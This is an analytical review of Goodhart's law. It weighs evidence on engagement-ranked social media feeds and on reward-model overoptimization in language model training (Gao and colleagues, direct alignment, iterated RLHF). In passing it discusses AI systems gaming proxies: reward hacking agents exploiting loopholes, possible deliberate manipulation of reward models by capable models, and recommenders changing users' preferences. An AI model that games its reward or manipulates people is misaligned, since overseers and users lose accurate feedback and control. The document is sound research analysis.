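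In June, *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) reported an audit of X that used AI agents in place of human users. X's "For You" feed contained 39.2% more toxic posts and 32.3% more polarizing posts than its chronological "Following" feed. The increase in toxic posts was 80.3% for left-leaning users and not significant for right-leaning users. These increases are relative, so they could amount to few extra posts if toxic posts are rare. But they suggest that the feed selects for the kind of post that made people colder in Piccardi and colleagues' experiment.

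In an audit, researchers can also ask people what they think of the posts. Before Twitter became X, Milli, Carroll and colleagues showed users tweets from their ranked and chronological feeds. The ranking favoured angry tweets attacking the other political side, which users said made them feel worse about that side. Users did not prefer the political tweets that the ranking selected. If stated preferences are a fair measure of the goal, then for political tweets the ranking raised the proxy without a matching gain for the user. This tests benefit and loss more directly than anything in the polarization experiments. But the result may not hold for sport or entertainment, and what people say they want can be as imperfect a guide as what they click.

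*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, August 2026) also came closer to measuring the gap between proxy and goal than a study of polarization can. The researchers surveyed 715 US users of X about 19 basic values, from humility to hedonism, and scored the posts in each person's two feeds against the same list. X was more likely to promote posts that conflicted with a person's values than posts that matched them. Stanford HAI summarized the study as X mistaking outrage for interest, because people engaged more with posts they disagreed with. Replies made up only 6.8% of interactions, but Epstein told 404 Media that the algorithm seemed to learn more from them than from other kinds of engagement. This suggests that the error in the engagement score is partly systematic and favours a particular kind of post. The study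 still does not measure the shortfall, because a post that conflicts with someone's values may be worth reading. The two feeds also draw on different accounts, so the wider pool may explain part of the difference.

*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares the engagement ranking of feeds with a ranking by the values that users wanted to see. It uses Kendall's tau, the share of pairs of posts that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Tau averaged 0.06, meaning that the rankings agreed on about 53% of pairs, when chance would give 50%. For individual feeds, it ranged from −0.57 to 0.67.

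Jahanbakhsh and colleagues conclude that current algorithms fundamentally fail to reflect what users want, which is a stronger claim than the figure supports. The posts in a ranked feed have already passed the platform's selection, and in the earlier equal-variance example, selection alone cut the correlation between score and worth from 0.71 to about 0.25. A tau near zero within the feed is therefore compatible with an engagement score that is useful for choosing which posts enter the feed.

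### What assigning individuals at random misses

An experiment that assigns individuals to different feeds measures what happens when one person's feed changes while the rest of the platform stays the same. Any effect that reaches both groups cancels out of the comparison.

The angrier writing described earlier would be one such effect. Suppose it makes everyone on a platform 3 degrees colder towards the other party, and a person's own ranked feed makes them a further 0.5 degrees colder. The people assigned to a chronological feed still read the angrier posts, so the experiment finds an effect of 0.5 degrees. That is the correct figure for one person switching feeds, but the ranking's total effect is 3.5 degrees.

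In a November commentary, *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, Clementson (2026) argues that such effects should be taken seriously. He describes engagement ranking as a selection environment that rewards some messages, so that people who post learn which ones spread and the supply available to everyone gradually changes. He argues that mixed findings about short-term persuasion can therefore coexist with serious risks to the wider information supply.

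This argument is about what the experiments leave out and adds no evidence that the supply has changed. It is consistent with a large effect on the supply, a small one or none, so other research is needed to estimate the size.

Some of that research concerns the rewards. In *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the feeds of the 806 people in Milli and colleagues' audit by account instead of by tweet. Accounts that posted more agitating content gained more visibility in the ranked feed, as did accounts that Elon Musk replied to or retweeted. Right-leaning accounts gained more than left-leaning ones, but this difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for posting style, verification and Musk's attention.

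Authors therefore stood to gain from agitating their readers, or at least agitation and gain went together. The data cover about two weeks in February 2023 and cannot show whether anyone changed what they posted as a result. The politicians and parties mentioned earlier, who became less civil or more negative because it got attention, are better evidence that people change what they post, but not of how much the overall supply of posts changed.

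People also affect one another through the network. Someone whose feed makes them less hostile may share fewer hostile posts, and their friends then see fewer of them, whichever experimental group the friends are in. Stray and colleagues expect these effects to strengthen the benefits of their rankings if a platform used the rankings for everyone. Their experiment could not test this, because the participants were a tiny fraction of each platform's users.

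A simulation can change the feed for everyone. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello, 2026) models how Italian Twitter users retweeted politicians and news outlets between 2018 and 2022. The model first estimates which posts each user sees, based on how often each account posts and what similar users have retweeted, and then which of those posts the user retweets. The researchers fitted six parameters to each month's data, then simulated the same months again with a chronological feed.

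In the simulation, moving everyone to a chronological feed spread users' attention over more accounts and made audiences less segregated in every month. Segregation here means accounts fall into clusters, each with its own audience. Retweeting fell modestly. An experiment on individuals would miss the change in segregation because segregation is a property of the whole network.

The simulation provides evidence, but that evidence is only as good as the model. The model predicted the following month better than assuming no change, in every month except March 2020, when Covid-19 reached Italy. Its simulated segregation values correlated moderately with the real ones (0.61) and were generally too high. Nobody checked the chronological results against a real switch to a chronological feed.

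Some evidence points the other way. In the real feeds that Efstratiou and colleagues studied, participants who saw the same accounts were more likely to share a political leaning under the chronological feed than under the ranked one. This measure covers what Americans had in their feeds, whereas the Italian one covers what people retweeted. Still, the conflict is a reason not to assume that a chronological feed would reduce segregation everywhere.

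Pisani and colleagues' simulation also assumes that politicians and news outlets publish exactly what they published in reality, even after the feed changes. The study therefore provides some evidence about effects through the network, but it doesn't test Clementson's claim that ranking changes what people post. It also doesn't measure attitudes, so less segregated audiences might feel just as hostile towards each other.

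The experiments also do not measure the effects of earlier exposure. Most participants had used ranked feeds for years beforehand, and switching the ranking off does not erase what they learned or unfollow the accounts they found through it. The X experiment provides direct evidence that this matters, since seven weeks of ranking changed whom people followed. Even its chronological users may have used the ranked feed in earlier years, in which case the effect of switching it on may understate the effect of a first encounter.

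In some experiments, people stop using a platform altogether. Gauthier and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment in which leaving Facebook reduced political polarization. In another, during the 2020 election, leaving reduced self-reported net votes for Trump, although the effect fell short of the threshold the researchers had set in advance. Leaving a platform removes news, friends and advertisements along with the ranking, so these experiments cannot show how much of the effect came from the ranking.

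## Judging whether small effects count for or against the law

Changing one person's feed for a few weeks or months seems to move political polarization by a few hundredths of a standard deviation at most. A critic of Goodhart's law can call this a failed prediction. A defender can answer that the law predicts no larger effect from a weak optimizer. Which position the evidence favors depends on how strongly each view of recommenders led us to expect small effects.

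### Three hypotheses about recommenders

The harmless-proxy hypothesis is that engagement never diverges from the goal in a way that matters, however hard a platform optimizes. The weak-pressure hypothesis is that the two diverge more as optimization pressure rises, but today's feeds apply too little effective pressure to do much harm. The large-damage hypothesis is that today's recommenders already do a great deal of harm.

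Under Bayes' rule, we multiply each hypothesis's prior probability by the chance of the evidence if that hypothesis is true, then rescale the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance that the experiments find small effects is 0.9 if proxies are harmless, 0.8 if pressure is weak and 0.1 if the damage is large. If each hypothesis starts with a probability of one third, the products are 0.30, 0.27 and 0.03. Dividing by their sum gives updated probabilities of 0.50, 0.44 and 0.06.

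Small effects therefore lower the probability of large damage from 33% to 6%. They barely help us choose between the other two hypotheses, because we would expect nearly the same result under either.

Small effects also count somewhat against Goodhart's law. The gap between proxy and goal grows with pressure under both the weak-pressure and large-damage hypotheses, so the law's probability falls from 67% to 50%. How much someone should change their estimate depends on what they believed beforehand. A person who ruled out large damage and split evenly between the other two hypotheses goes from 50% to 47%. A person who gave large damage 80% and the others 10% each goes from 90% to 64%.

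The next table shows how the result changes with the assumptions. Each row changes one thing from the original example.

| Assumption | Harmless proxy | Weak pressure | Large damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.06 |
| Large damage starts at 0.8, the others at 0.1 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Weak pressure starts at 0.2, the others at 0.4 | 0.64 | 0.29 | 0.07 |
| Chance of small effects under large damage is 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
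| Two independent experiments find small effects | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.01 |

Someone might start out less confident that feeds optimize only weakly, because a feed like X's probably selects posts two or three standard deviations above average in predicted engagement, which is not obviously weak. A defender of Goodhart's law could instead say that feeds optimize fairly hard but have little influence on politics, which is a different and arguably better hypothesis.

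The most doubtful figure is the 0.1 chance of finding small effects if the damage is large. It assumes that the experiments would probably detect serious harm, but they cannot detect a change in what everybody posts, and most of them measured polarization rather than what users got out of the feed. Suppose half the probability of large damage comes from harms of this kind, and that the experiments would have a 0.8 chance of finding small effects in those cases. The average chance of finding small effects despite large damage is then 0.45, and the probability of large damage after taking the experiments into account is 21%.

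The last row is too optimistic for the same reason. Experiments that assign individuals to feeds miss the same kinds of harm, so a second null result adds little evidence about those harms. More of these experiments would also do little to distinguish harmless proxies from weak pressure, since even ten fully independent ones would favour harmless proxies by only about three to one.

### The case that feeds are already failing

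Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, presents recommenders as a leading case of a badly chosen objective. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he calls content selection on social media "perhaps the clearest example" of why technology should follow human values instead of shaping people. An algorithm that maximizes clicks over the long term can show people what they already like, or it can change people so that their clicks become easier to predict. Russell expects algorithms to learn to change people, but he says only that this may be contributing to polarization and extremism. He had gone further in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, which listed the resurgence of fascism among the results.

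Freitas-Groff (2021), in *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, accepted that a sufficiently sophisticated system would change users' preferences to make them more predictable, but doubted that current systems do. Making people more predictable is hard, and a platform gains much more by showing them things they already want to click on. This argument resembles the weak-pressure hypothesis applied to one mechanism, although Freitas-Groff was questioning Russell's claim, not defending Goodhart's law.

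*Estimating and Penalizing Preference Shift in Recommender Systems* (2021) supports Russell's claim about the incentive to shift users' preferences, but mainly for recommenders trained over a long horizon, for example by reinforcement learning. Most ranking formulas optimize only for the next reaction. The paper warns that short-horizon systems can still shift preferences in systematic and undesirable ways, so a short horizon weakens Russell's argument but does not refute it.

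The case is stronger if it doesn't rest on manipulation. Cunningham and colleagues collected evidence from inside the platforms that the most engaging posts are often poor ones. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in 2018 that people engage more with content as it approaches the limit of what Facebook allows, even when they say afterwards that they don't like it. A 2020 analysis at Facebook found that users were more likely to rate posts with very high reach, especially those in the top 1% or 2%, "bad for the world" and less likely to rate them "good for the world". Between 60% and 80% of the 20 most-viewed posts and links listed in Facebook's successive reports over 2021 and 2022 failed basic quality checks.

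This is roughly what extremal Goodhart would look like. But reach also depends on resharing and luck, and low quality isn't quite the same as low value to the user. Cunningham's *Ranking by Engagement* separates clickbait and spam, which tend to drive people away in the long run, from "sensitive" content such as partisan speech, which tends to keep them. Platforms that asked users about sensitive content were often disappointed that users felt fairly positive about it. A feed full of partisan speech could therefore be bad for a country's politics and still give many users what they want.

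### The case that large harms are unproven

Budak, Nyhan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* that researchers have not established large effects of algorithms on what people see or believe. They think audience demand explains more of the exposure to false and extreme content. On YouTube, 6.3% of users accounted for about 80% of exposure to extremist channels in the second half of 2020, while only 0.4% of the algorithm's recommendations pointed to videos from such channels. When the far-right network Parler went offline in January 2021, total consumption of fringe content did not noticeably fall, because people moved to similar sites. In another study, bots given the viewing histories of real YouTube users followed the site's recommendations and ended up with videos that were less partisan than those the users had chosen.

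Budak and colleagues review research on false and inflammatory content, mostly in the United States and Western Europe. They leave out mental health and well-being, and they do not say that social media is harmless. They expect people's feeds to contain more false and extreme content outside these regions, partly because platforms put less effort into moderation there. They also think that questions about the total effect of social media on society are probably unanswerable.

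Their evidence bears mainly on the large-damage hypothesis. It doesn't show that engagement is a good proxy, so it can at most slightly favour the explanation that the proxy is harmless over the explanation that optimisation pressure is weak. It is compatible with Russell's argument that platforms have chosen the wrong objective, but it contradicts the larger claims about the effects that choice has already had.

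The concentration they describe also makes average effects harder to interpret. Suppose a ranking raises polarization by 0.03 standard deviations on average, but the whole effect falls on 6.3% of users. Each of those users then moves by nearly half a standard deviation, which is a large effect. In the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe, participants from several platforms said they frequently saw large differences between groups of users, while others thought such differences were fairly rare. Budak and colleagues recommend measuring exposure among the heaviest consumers of false and extreme content, which would help to settle how common these uneven effects are.

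Neither Russell nor Budak and colleagues defend the law by saying that feeds optimize too weakly. Marklund and colleagues take a related view of AI agents in general, but do not apply it to the feed experiments. They describe most published examples of reward hacking, in which an agent exploits a loophole in its objective, as benign, and expect catastrophe only once agents are capable enough.

### Whether the weak-pressure reply can excuse any result

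If the experiments had found large effects, many people would have counted them as evidence for Goodhart's law. If small effects are also consistent with the law because the optimizer was weak, then no result could have counted against the law, and it predicted nothing. This objection is fair against anyone who estimates the optimization pressure from the effects, because their only evidence that the pressure was low is the small effects they are trying to explain.

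A defender of the law can do better by stating probabilities. If they give small effects an 80% chance under weak pressure, they have to give large effects a 20% chance. If large effects have a 10% chance under one of the other two hypotheses and a 90% chance under the other, finding them would have lowered the probability of weak pressure from 33% to 17%. The defender also has to stop citing feeds as an example of large harm, since weak pressure and large damage are rival explanations.

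Committing to a prediction is more useful before anyone knows the experiment's result. The weak-pressure hypothesis makes at least four predictions about the gap between engagement and what users want.

| Change to the feed | Prediction | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Rank more strongly by the same score | Gap widens | Users value the posts as much as those from a ranking built on their stated wishes |
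| Predict engagement more accurately | Gap widens | What users value rises as fast as engagement |
| Expose people for longer | Gap widens | Gap stays the same or shrinks over months and years |
| Rank by a better proxy | Gap narrows | Users value the new selection no more than the old one |

The prediction about longer exposure follows from the version of the hypothesis in which a feed changes its users or gradually reduces their goodwill. Noise alone would produce the same gap on the last day as on the first.

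### Stronger ranking by the same score

None of the feed experiments described so far tested the first prediction. Turning a ranking on or off usually changes the pool of posts as well, and it gives only two levels of pressure. The finding that posts with very high reach get worse ratings is suggestive, but nobody randomly assigned the reach.

A platform could run a direct test. For one group of users, it would rank posts by predicted engagement. For another, it would rank them by predicted answers to survey questions, such as whether a post is worth the user's time. Half of each group would see posts from the top 10% of the ranking and half from the top 1%, and all users would rate a random sample of the posts they saw.

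If scores and worth jointly follow a bell curve, each ranking's gain in worth at the top 10% is 1.75 standard deviations multiplied by the ranking's correlation with worth. At the top 1%, the multiplier is 2.67 standard deviations. The difference between the two rankings should then be about 50% larger at the top 1%, whatever the two correlations are. The harmless-proxy hypothesis predicts little or no difference at either level. The test would need many users because predicted survey answers are also a poor proxy. One platform told Cunningham and colleagues' workshop that its predictions typically had a correlation of only about 0.2 with users' actual answers.

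The same test could detect overoptimization. If users rated the top 1% by engagement lower than the top 10%, selecting more strictly for engagement would make the feed worse. The difference between the rankings could grow by half without this happening, since both sets of ratings might still be rising.

### Better prediction of engagement

A more accurate model finds posts that are more engaging without searching through more posts. Suppose a search raises the predicted score by 2.6 standard deviations, and half the variance in real engagement reflects what users value. Raising the correlation between predicted and real engagement from 0.5 to 0.71 increases the gain in real engagement from 1.3 to about 1.85 standard deviations. Half of that gain is value to the user, so the benefit and the gap between engagement and value both grow from 0.65 to about 0.92.

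The closest test comes from Netflix. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) covers more than 8.5 million subscribers over 60 days in early 2025. One group kept a frozen version of the recommender, while the other received every improvement Netflix released during that time. The improvements raised viewing hours by 0.37% and the number of different titles people played by 1.2%. Positive ratings rose by 0.57%, and the number of titles people either finished or watched for at least 45 minutes on the first day rose by 1.3%.

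Users tried more titles and rated a slightly smaller share of them positively, which would fit a widening gap. Aridor and colleagues suggest that the extra titles were marginal ones that users would otherwise have skipped. After allowing for this, they could not establish whether the improved recommendations led users to better or worse titles. Either way, users found more titles they liked, so the experiment gives no sign of a loss.

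The Netflix updates are an imperfect test because some of them changed how much weight the system gave to plays, viewing time and ratings, so the objective was not fixed. Ratings were also part of what Netflix optimized, so they are not a fully independent measure of the goal. The change was also modest, as Aridor and colleagues estimated that the increase in days with a play was about 5% of what Netflix would lose by going back to the main recommendation method of ten years ago.

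Studies of better prediction often measure only engagement. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), also about Netflix, estimates how much the recommender adds to viewing but makes no precise claims about consumer welfare, because the welfare implications depend on why people follow recommendations.

### Longer exposure

Facebook kept a group of users on a ranking with fewer quality terms, mainly by switching off the penalties for clickbait and for sites stuffed with advertisements. According to Cunningham and colleagues, these users were more active after one month, viewing about 0.4% more posts, but less active than everyone else after two years. When YouTube demoted "trashy" videos, watch time fell by 0.5% in the first three weeks, then recovered, and by three months it was higher than in the comparison group.

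Both cases support the prediction that a proxy can look good at first and fail later. But the proxy was short-term activity and the goal was long-term use, which matters more directly to the company than to its users. Engagement ranking as a whole does not seem to drive people away over time. Twitter kept some users on a chronological feed from 2016, and a 2022 paper found that they saw about 38% fewer posts a day than other users. Habit could explain part of the difference, so continued use is weak evidence that people are glad to have the feed.

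For polarization and well-being, the prediction remains largely untested. The polarization experiments lasted from ten days to six months, but they changed different things on different platforms, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of time. In 2018, Facebook surveyed 100,000 people to compare its new "meaningful social interactions" ranking with the old one after six months, and found no difference in general well-being. Because that experiment changed the proxy, it provides little evidence about longer exposure to the same one.

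### Better proxies

This prediction has the best support. Facebook trained a model on small signs of dislike, such as pressing the X in the corner of a post, and added its predictions to the ranking. In surveys, users became 3.3% more likely to call posts worth their time, and viral inflammatory content fell by 8% to 10%. The model learned from the dislikes rather than the surveys, so the improvement in survey answers is not circular. In a separate 15-day test, Facebook ranked political posts partly by whether users would find them worth their time, and views of misinformation fell by 12%.

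Adding dislikes raised users' ratings, which should not have happened if engagement already captured everything they cared about. This result is evidence against the strict form of the harmless-proxy hypothesis, although its supporters could reasonably say that 3.3% is too little to matter. It also doesn't show whether the gap between engagement and what users care about grows with optimization pressure. An experiment with stronger ranking would test that, but it is missing.

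The rankings that Stray and colleagues tested are a poor test of this prediction. Their purpose was to make politics less hostile, not to measure better what each user wanted, so the slightly worse experiences that users reported do not count against the prediction.

### Why noise cannot explain a small loss

Independent noise in engagement measurements reduces the benefit users get from a feed that selects posts by engagement, but it doesn't turn that benefit into a loss. A defender of the law therefore can't explain why users end up slightly worse off by saying that engagement is a noisy measure and that feeds select on it weakly. If users really are worse off than they would be with a random selection of the same posts, the defender has to name a different mechanism and accept its other predictions.

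For example, suppose users rate posts from the top 10% of a ranking 0.10 standard deviations below randomly chosen ones. If this is because engagement correlates slightly negatively with worth (about −0.06), posts from the top 1% should be rated about 0.15 standard deviations below random ones. If instead the random posts came from a better pool, such as accounts the user follows, and the score's only flaw is noise, selecting a smaller top share should narrow the gap and could eventually reverse it.

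Noise does not explain a small rise in polarization any better, because errors unrelated to hostility do not favor hostile posts.

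## Measuring how the gap grows in language models

With language models, researchers can raise the optimization pressure on a fixed proxy step by step, which no feed experiment has done. They can also define the goal in advance, so they can measure it at every level of pressure.

### A model in place of the human judge

Reward models, the usual proxies for what people want from chatbots, learn from people's choices between pairs of answers. To measure the gap between the proxy and the goal, a researcher would need people to judge huge numbers of answers at every level of optimization pressure.

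Gao and colleagues avoided that cost in 2022 by using a large reward model in place of human judges. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network, and its scores defined the goal. The researchers used it to label the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those labels. They optimized a language model against each proxy, by best-of-n or by reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model.

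One of their test questions was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The language model's first attempt was a muddled passage about mussels, with a gold score of −0.52. Of ten answers, a small proxy scored "A sponge" highest, which raised the gold score to 0.48. Of 100 answers, the proxy scored one about a tornado highest (0.90, against 0.23 for the sponge), but its gold score was −0.34. Of 30,000 answers, it scored a pothole highest, and the gold score went back up to 0.55. Because results for single questions are this erratic, the researchers averaged over many.

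The gold model stands in for a person, so the experiment can't capture any difference between the model's scores and what people want. The gold model and the proxies are also similar systems, so they may share mistakes that a human judge would notice.

### The shape of the curve

Gao and colleagues measured pressure by d, the square root of the KL divergence, and found that two formulas described the gold score well:

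best-of-n: R = d(a − b d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b ln d)

R is the average gain in the gold score over the unoptimized model. The coefficient a sets the initial gain and b sets the later decline, and both differ between the two methods.

The square root makes the curves easy to compare with the noise model. In the earlier equal-variance example, the goal gain is 0.92d for ten options, 0.94d for a thousand and 0.96d for a million. Noise alone therefore gives almost a straight line, with b close to zero, so something else must explain the bend in the measured curves.

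For best-of-n, the gain is ad − bd². Its rate of change, a − 2bd, is zero at d = a/2b, where the gain peaks at a²/4b. (A caption in the paper gives a/2b as the highest score, but a/2b is the value of d at the peak.) The gain returns to zero at d = a/b, twice as far as the peak. Because KL divergence is d², reaching that point takes four times as many nats as reaching the peak.

The table shows a curve with invented coefficients, a = 1 and b = 0.25.

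| Answers searched | KL divergence (nats) | d | Gold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 150 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 4.00 | 0.00 |

In this example, overoptimization begins at about 150 answers, where the gold score peaks, but the score doesn't fall below its starting value until 24 million. Someone who stopped at 1,000 would see a 5% drop from the peak and might dismiss it as chance. Like most of the mechanisms described earlier, this curve shows only gains at low pressure.

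The formula for reinforcement learning peaks where ln d = a/b − 1. It returns to zero at e (about 2.7) times that distance, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak. The formula cannot be right very close to the start, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

The best evidence for the first formula is a prediction that Gao and colleagues made in advance. They chose the formula using searches of up to 1,000 answers, then ran a search of 60,000, and the formula accurately predicted the new gold scores. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy's own scores, so their curves predict the goal better than they predict the gap between proxy and goal.

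They also tried adding a penalty for KL divergence during reinforcement learning, a common precaution. In their setup the penalty worked like stopping training early, since the model stopped changing sooner but its gold score at any given KL divergence was no better than without the penalty.

### What the two coefficients measure

Gao and colleagues attribute the two coefficients to different mechanisms. Noise in the proxy lowers a. The proxy's score rises roughly in proportion to d, so they treat the slope of that rise minus a as the amount of regressional Goodhart.

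They think extremal Goodhart is mostly responsible for b. As optimization continues, the language model's answers look less and less like those the proxy learned from. If longer answers were always better in the training data, for example, the proxy may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

This reading rests partly on elimination, since the kind of noise they assume cannot make the goal fall. It also fits the smooth decline in the coefficient b as the proxies grew, which would happen if larger proxies scored unfamiliar answers more accurately. In reinforcement learning, the coefficient a hardly depended on the proxy's size. But large errors concentrated on bad answers could also bend the curve, and the fits alone are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

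Causal Goodhart would look much like noise in these experiments. Gao and colleagues did not expect to see adversarial Goodhart, because their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately. They warn that the curves may not hold for models that can.

Other experiments confirm that the decline varies a lot between proxies. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten reward models on the same data with different shares of the labels reversed. Each served in turn as the gold model, with the other nine as proxies. The gold score hardly dropped in one setting, where regressional Goodhart dominated, but clearly declined in another. Optimizing against proxies that agreed with the gold model about equally often could lead to quite different degrees of overoptimization.

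A proxy's accuracy on ordinary answers is thus a poor guide to b, and a more accurate proxy can even give worse results. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026), an October study of story writing, used as its proxies language models that compared two stories. Those that reasoned before giving a verdict agreed with a 32-billion-parameter gold model more often than those that answered at once, but they produced worse writers in seven of eight matched comparisons.

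In one of those comparisons, the gold rating of the writer trained with a reasoning judge peaked at 803, then fell to 501. A writer trained with an off-the-shelf judge was at 542 by the same step, so the reasoning judge's extra training ultimately made it worse for training a writer. The writer trained with the quick judge peaked at 961, but the quick and reasoning judges were also trained by different methods, so reasoning itself may not explain the difference.

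### The same pattern in other settings

Researchers have found similar curves with direct alignment methods, which train a language model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested three of these methods on models with 1 billion to 6.9 billion parameters, which learned to summarize Reddit posts. GPT-4 judged quality by comparing the summaries with reference ones.

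Quality rose and then fell as the models moved further from their starting point. When the researchers constrained KL divergence only loosely, most models peaked after a quarter of the training data and then got worse. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the results, but a quadratic in d, the shape of their best-of-n formula, fitted about as well. The rise and fall is therefore better established than its exact form.

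Direct alignment methods don't use a separate reward model, but they still learn a proxy, in the form of an implicit score based on a limited set of comparisons. Those comparisons leave most possible answers unconstrained. Rafailov and colleagues showed in a toy problem that training can shift probability onto answers that never appeared in the data.

Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, studied small artificial worlds, such as grids and branching trees, where they could calculate the true reward exactly. They varied the worlds, the proxies and the optimization pressure. In 19.3% of their experiments, the true reward rose and then fell. That figure counts drops of any size and depends on their choice of proxies, some of which were close to the true reward. Still, an imperfect proxy usually did not cause a decline, even at high pressure.

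Their explanation is geometric. Each way of behaving in such a world corresponds to a point whose coordinates give how often the agent takes each action in each situation. The possible points form a solid with flat faces, and each reward corresponds to a direction. Optimizing the proxy means moving in its direction until reaching a face, then sliding along that face.

Suppose, for example, that a walker wants to get as far north as possible but follows a faulty compass that points 60 degrees east of north. Each metre walked still takes the walker half a metre north. Then the walker reaches a wall running from northwest to southeast. Following it southeast still gains about 0.26 metres in the compass's direction for every metre walked, so the walker carries on, even though each metre now leads 0.71 metres south.

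Karwowski and colleagues argue that optimizing a proxy can help at first and then do harm once the agent reaches a limit on what it can do. Each new limit turns the agent's path further from the proxy's direction, so a decline in the true goal becomes more likely as optimization pressure rises. A proxy closer to the goal is safer. They also found milder declines in agents that gave little weight to future rewards, which is loosely reassuring about feeds that predict only the next reaction.

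### How much optimization the data can support

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons improved the gold score, but they did not find a clean rule for by how much. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, September 2026) proposed that the achievable gain grows as the square root of either the KL budget or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller.

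In their mathematical model, the gold scores of possible answers follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. A share p of the answers suits any given question. If K is the KL budget and M the number of comparisons, then

gain ≤ σ √(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

The part with M comes from counting answers. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM suit the question. The data contain no information about any other answer, so no method can do better than picking the best of about 2pM. The √(2 ln n) bound on the expected maximum then gives the limit (the extra 1 covers the case where no compared answer suits the question). The part with K arises because a small departure from the original model can favour good answers only by a limited amount.

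Aouad and colleagues also show that the limit is nearly attainable. M comparisons are enough to compare every pair among about √(2M) answers and so rank them. Choosing from that ranking gets within a factor of about 1.4 of the limit when K and M are large.

The next table gives the limit for σ = 1 and p = 0.1. The budgets correspond to picking the best of 1,000 answers and the best of 60,000.

| Comparisons | Where the data become the limit | Largest gain at 5.9 nats | Largest gain at 10.0 nats |
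|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 4.8 nats | 3.10 | 3.10 |
| 6,000 | 7.1 nats | 3.44 | 3.77 |
| 300,000 | 11.0 nats | 3.44 | 4.47 |

With 600 comparisons, both budgets exceed what the data can support, so the larger budget cannot raise the limit. With 300,000 comparisons, the larger budget raises it by 30%. Returns from data diminish quickly. At 10 nats, using 500 times as many comparisons raises the limit by less than 50%.

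To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 billion to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. Each proxy then chose among up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new questions. They recorded each proxy's highest average gold gain at any search size.

For the smallest proxies, a line in √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variance in these peaks, compared with 99.0% for a line in ln M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. These results are strong evidence of sharply diminishing returns, but they barely distinguish the proposed rule from a plain logarithm. The square root's advantage was clearer for the larger proxies. When the researchers added noise that changed about a third of the labels, the rule still explained about 95% or 96% of the variance, though ln M did very slightly better for the smallest proxies.

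These tests cover only half of the rule. Each peak comes from the best search size for that proxy, so the tests show how the peak depends on the data, but not how data and KL budget jointly limit the gain.

Aouad and colleagues plot the gold gain against the size of the search for some of the proxies, but they do not fit the curve after the peak or state whether the gain then fell or levelled off.

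Their mathematical model implies that the gold score levels off. The model's ideal proxy gives each answer the best estimate of its gold score that the comparisons allow. Its average score for the chosen answers therefore equals their average gold score, and raising one must raise the other until the data run out. Such a proxy has no shortfall, although limited data can still make the forgone value large. A decline like the one in Gao and colleagues' experiments therefore means that the trained proxy was not ideal. For example, it may have given confident scores to answers unlike any it had learned from.

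### Retraining the proxy

The calculation mentioned earlier, that retraining a proxy on fresh human judgements reduces overoptimization, comes from Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning. Suppose the model travels a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a fresh proxy for each. Each round adds (d/k)(a − b ln(d/k)), so the total is

R = d(a − b ln d + b ln k)

Retraining therefore adds b d ln k to the gold score, which offsets part of the decline that b measures.

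The calculation assumes that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances from each round can be added together. It implausibly implies that the peak of the curve is k times as high with k rounds as with one, so ten rounds would bring ten times the best gain from a single round. Gao and colleagues expected the formula to fail once the rounds became short enough.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF with a 7-billion-parameter gold model and much smaller proxies. The gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed with each round, which is consistent with the formula. But the improvements faded after three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after four.

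The most reliable method was to pool the comparisons from every round and restart the language model from its original state each time. Gao and colleagues assume in their formula that the model continues from where the last round stopped. When Wolf and colleagues tried that, the model overoptimized early and did not recover, even with newer proxies. Retraining seems to prevent overoptimization better than it reverses it.

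### Capability and pressure

Gao and colleagues optimized language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same proxy and found that the larger model did not exploit it more. The larger model started with better answers and gained less from optimization. Its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence as the smaller model's, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost identical. These results count against treating a more capable model as a stronger optimizer.

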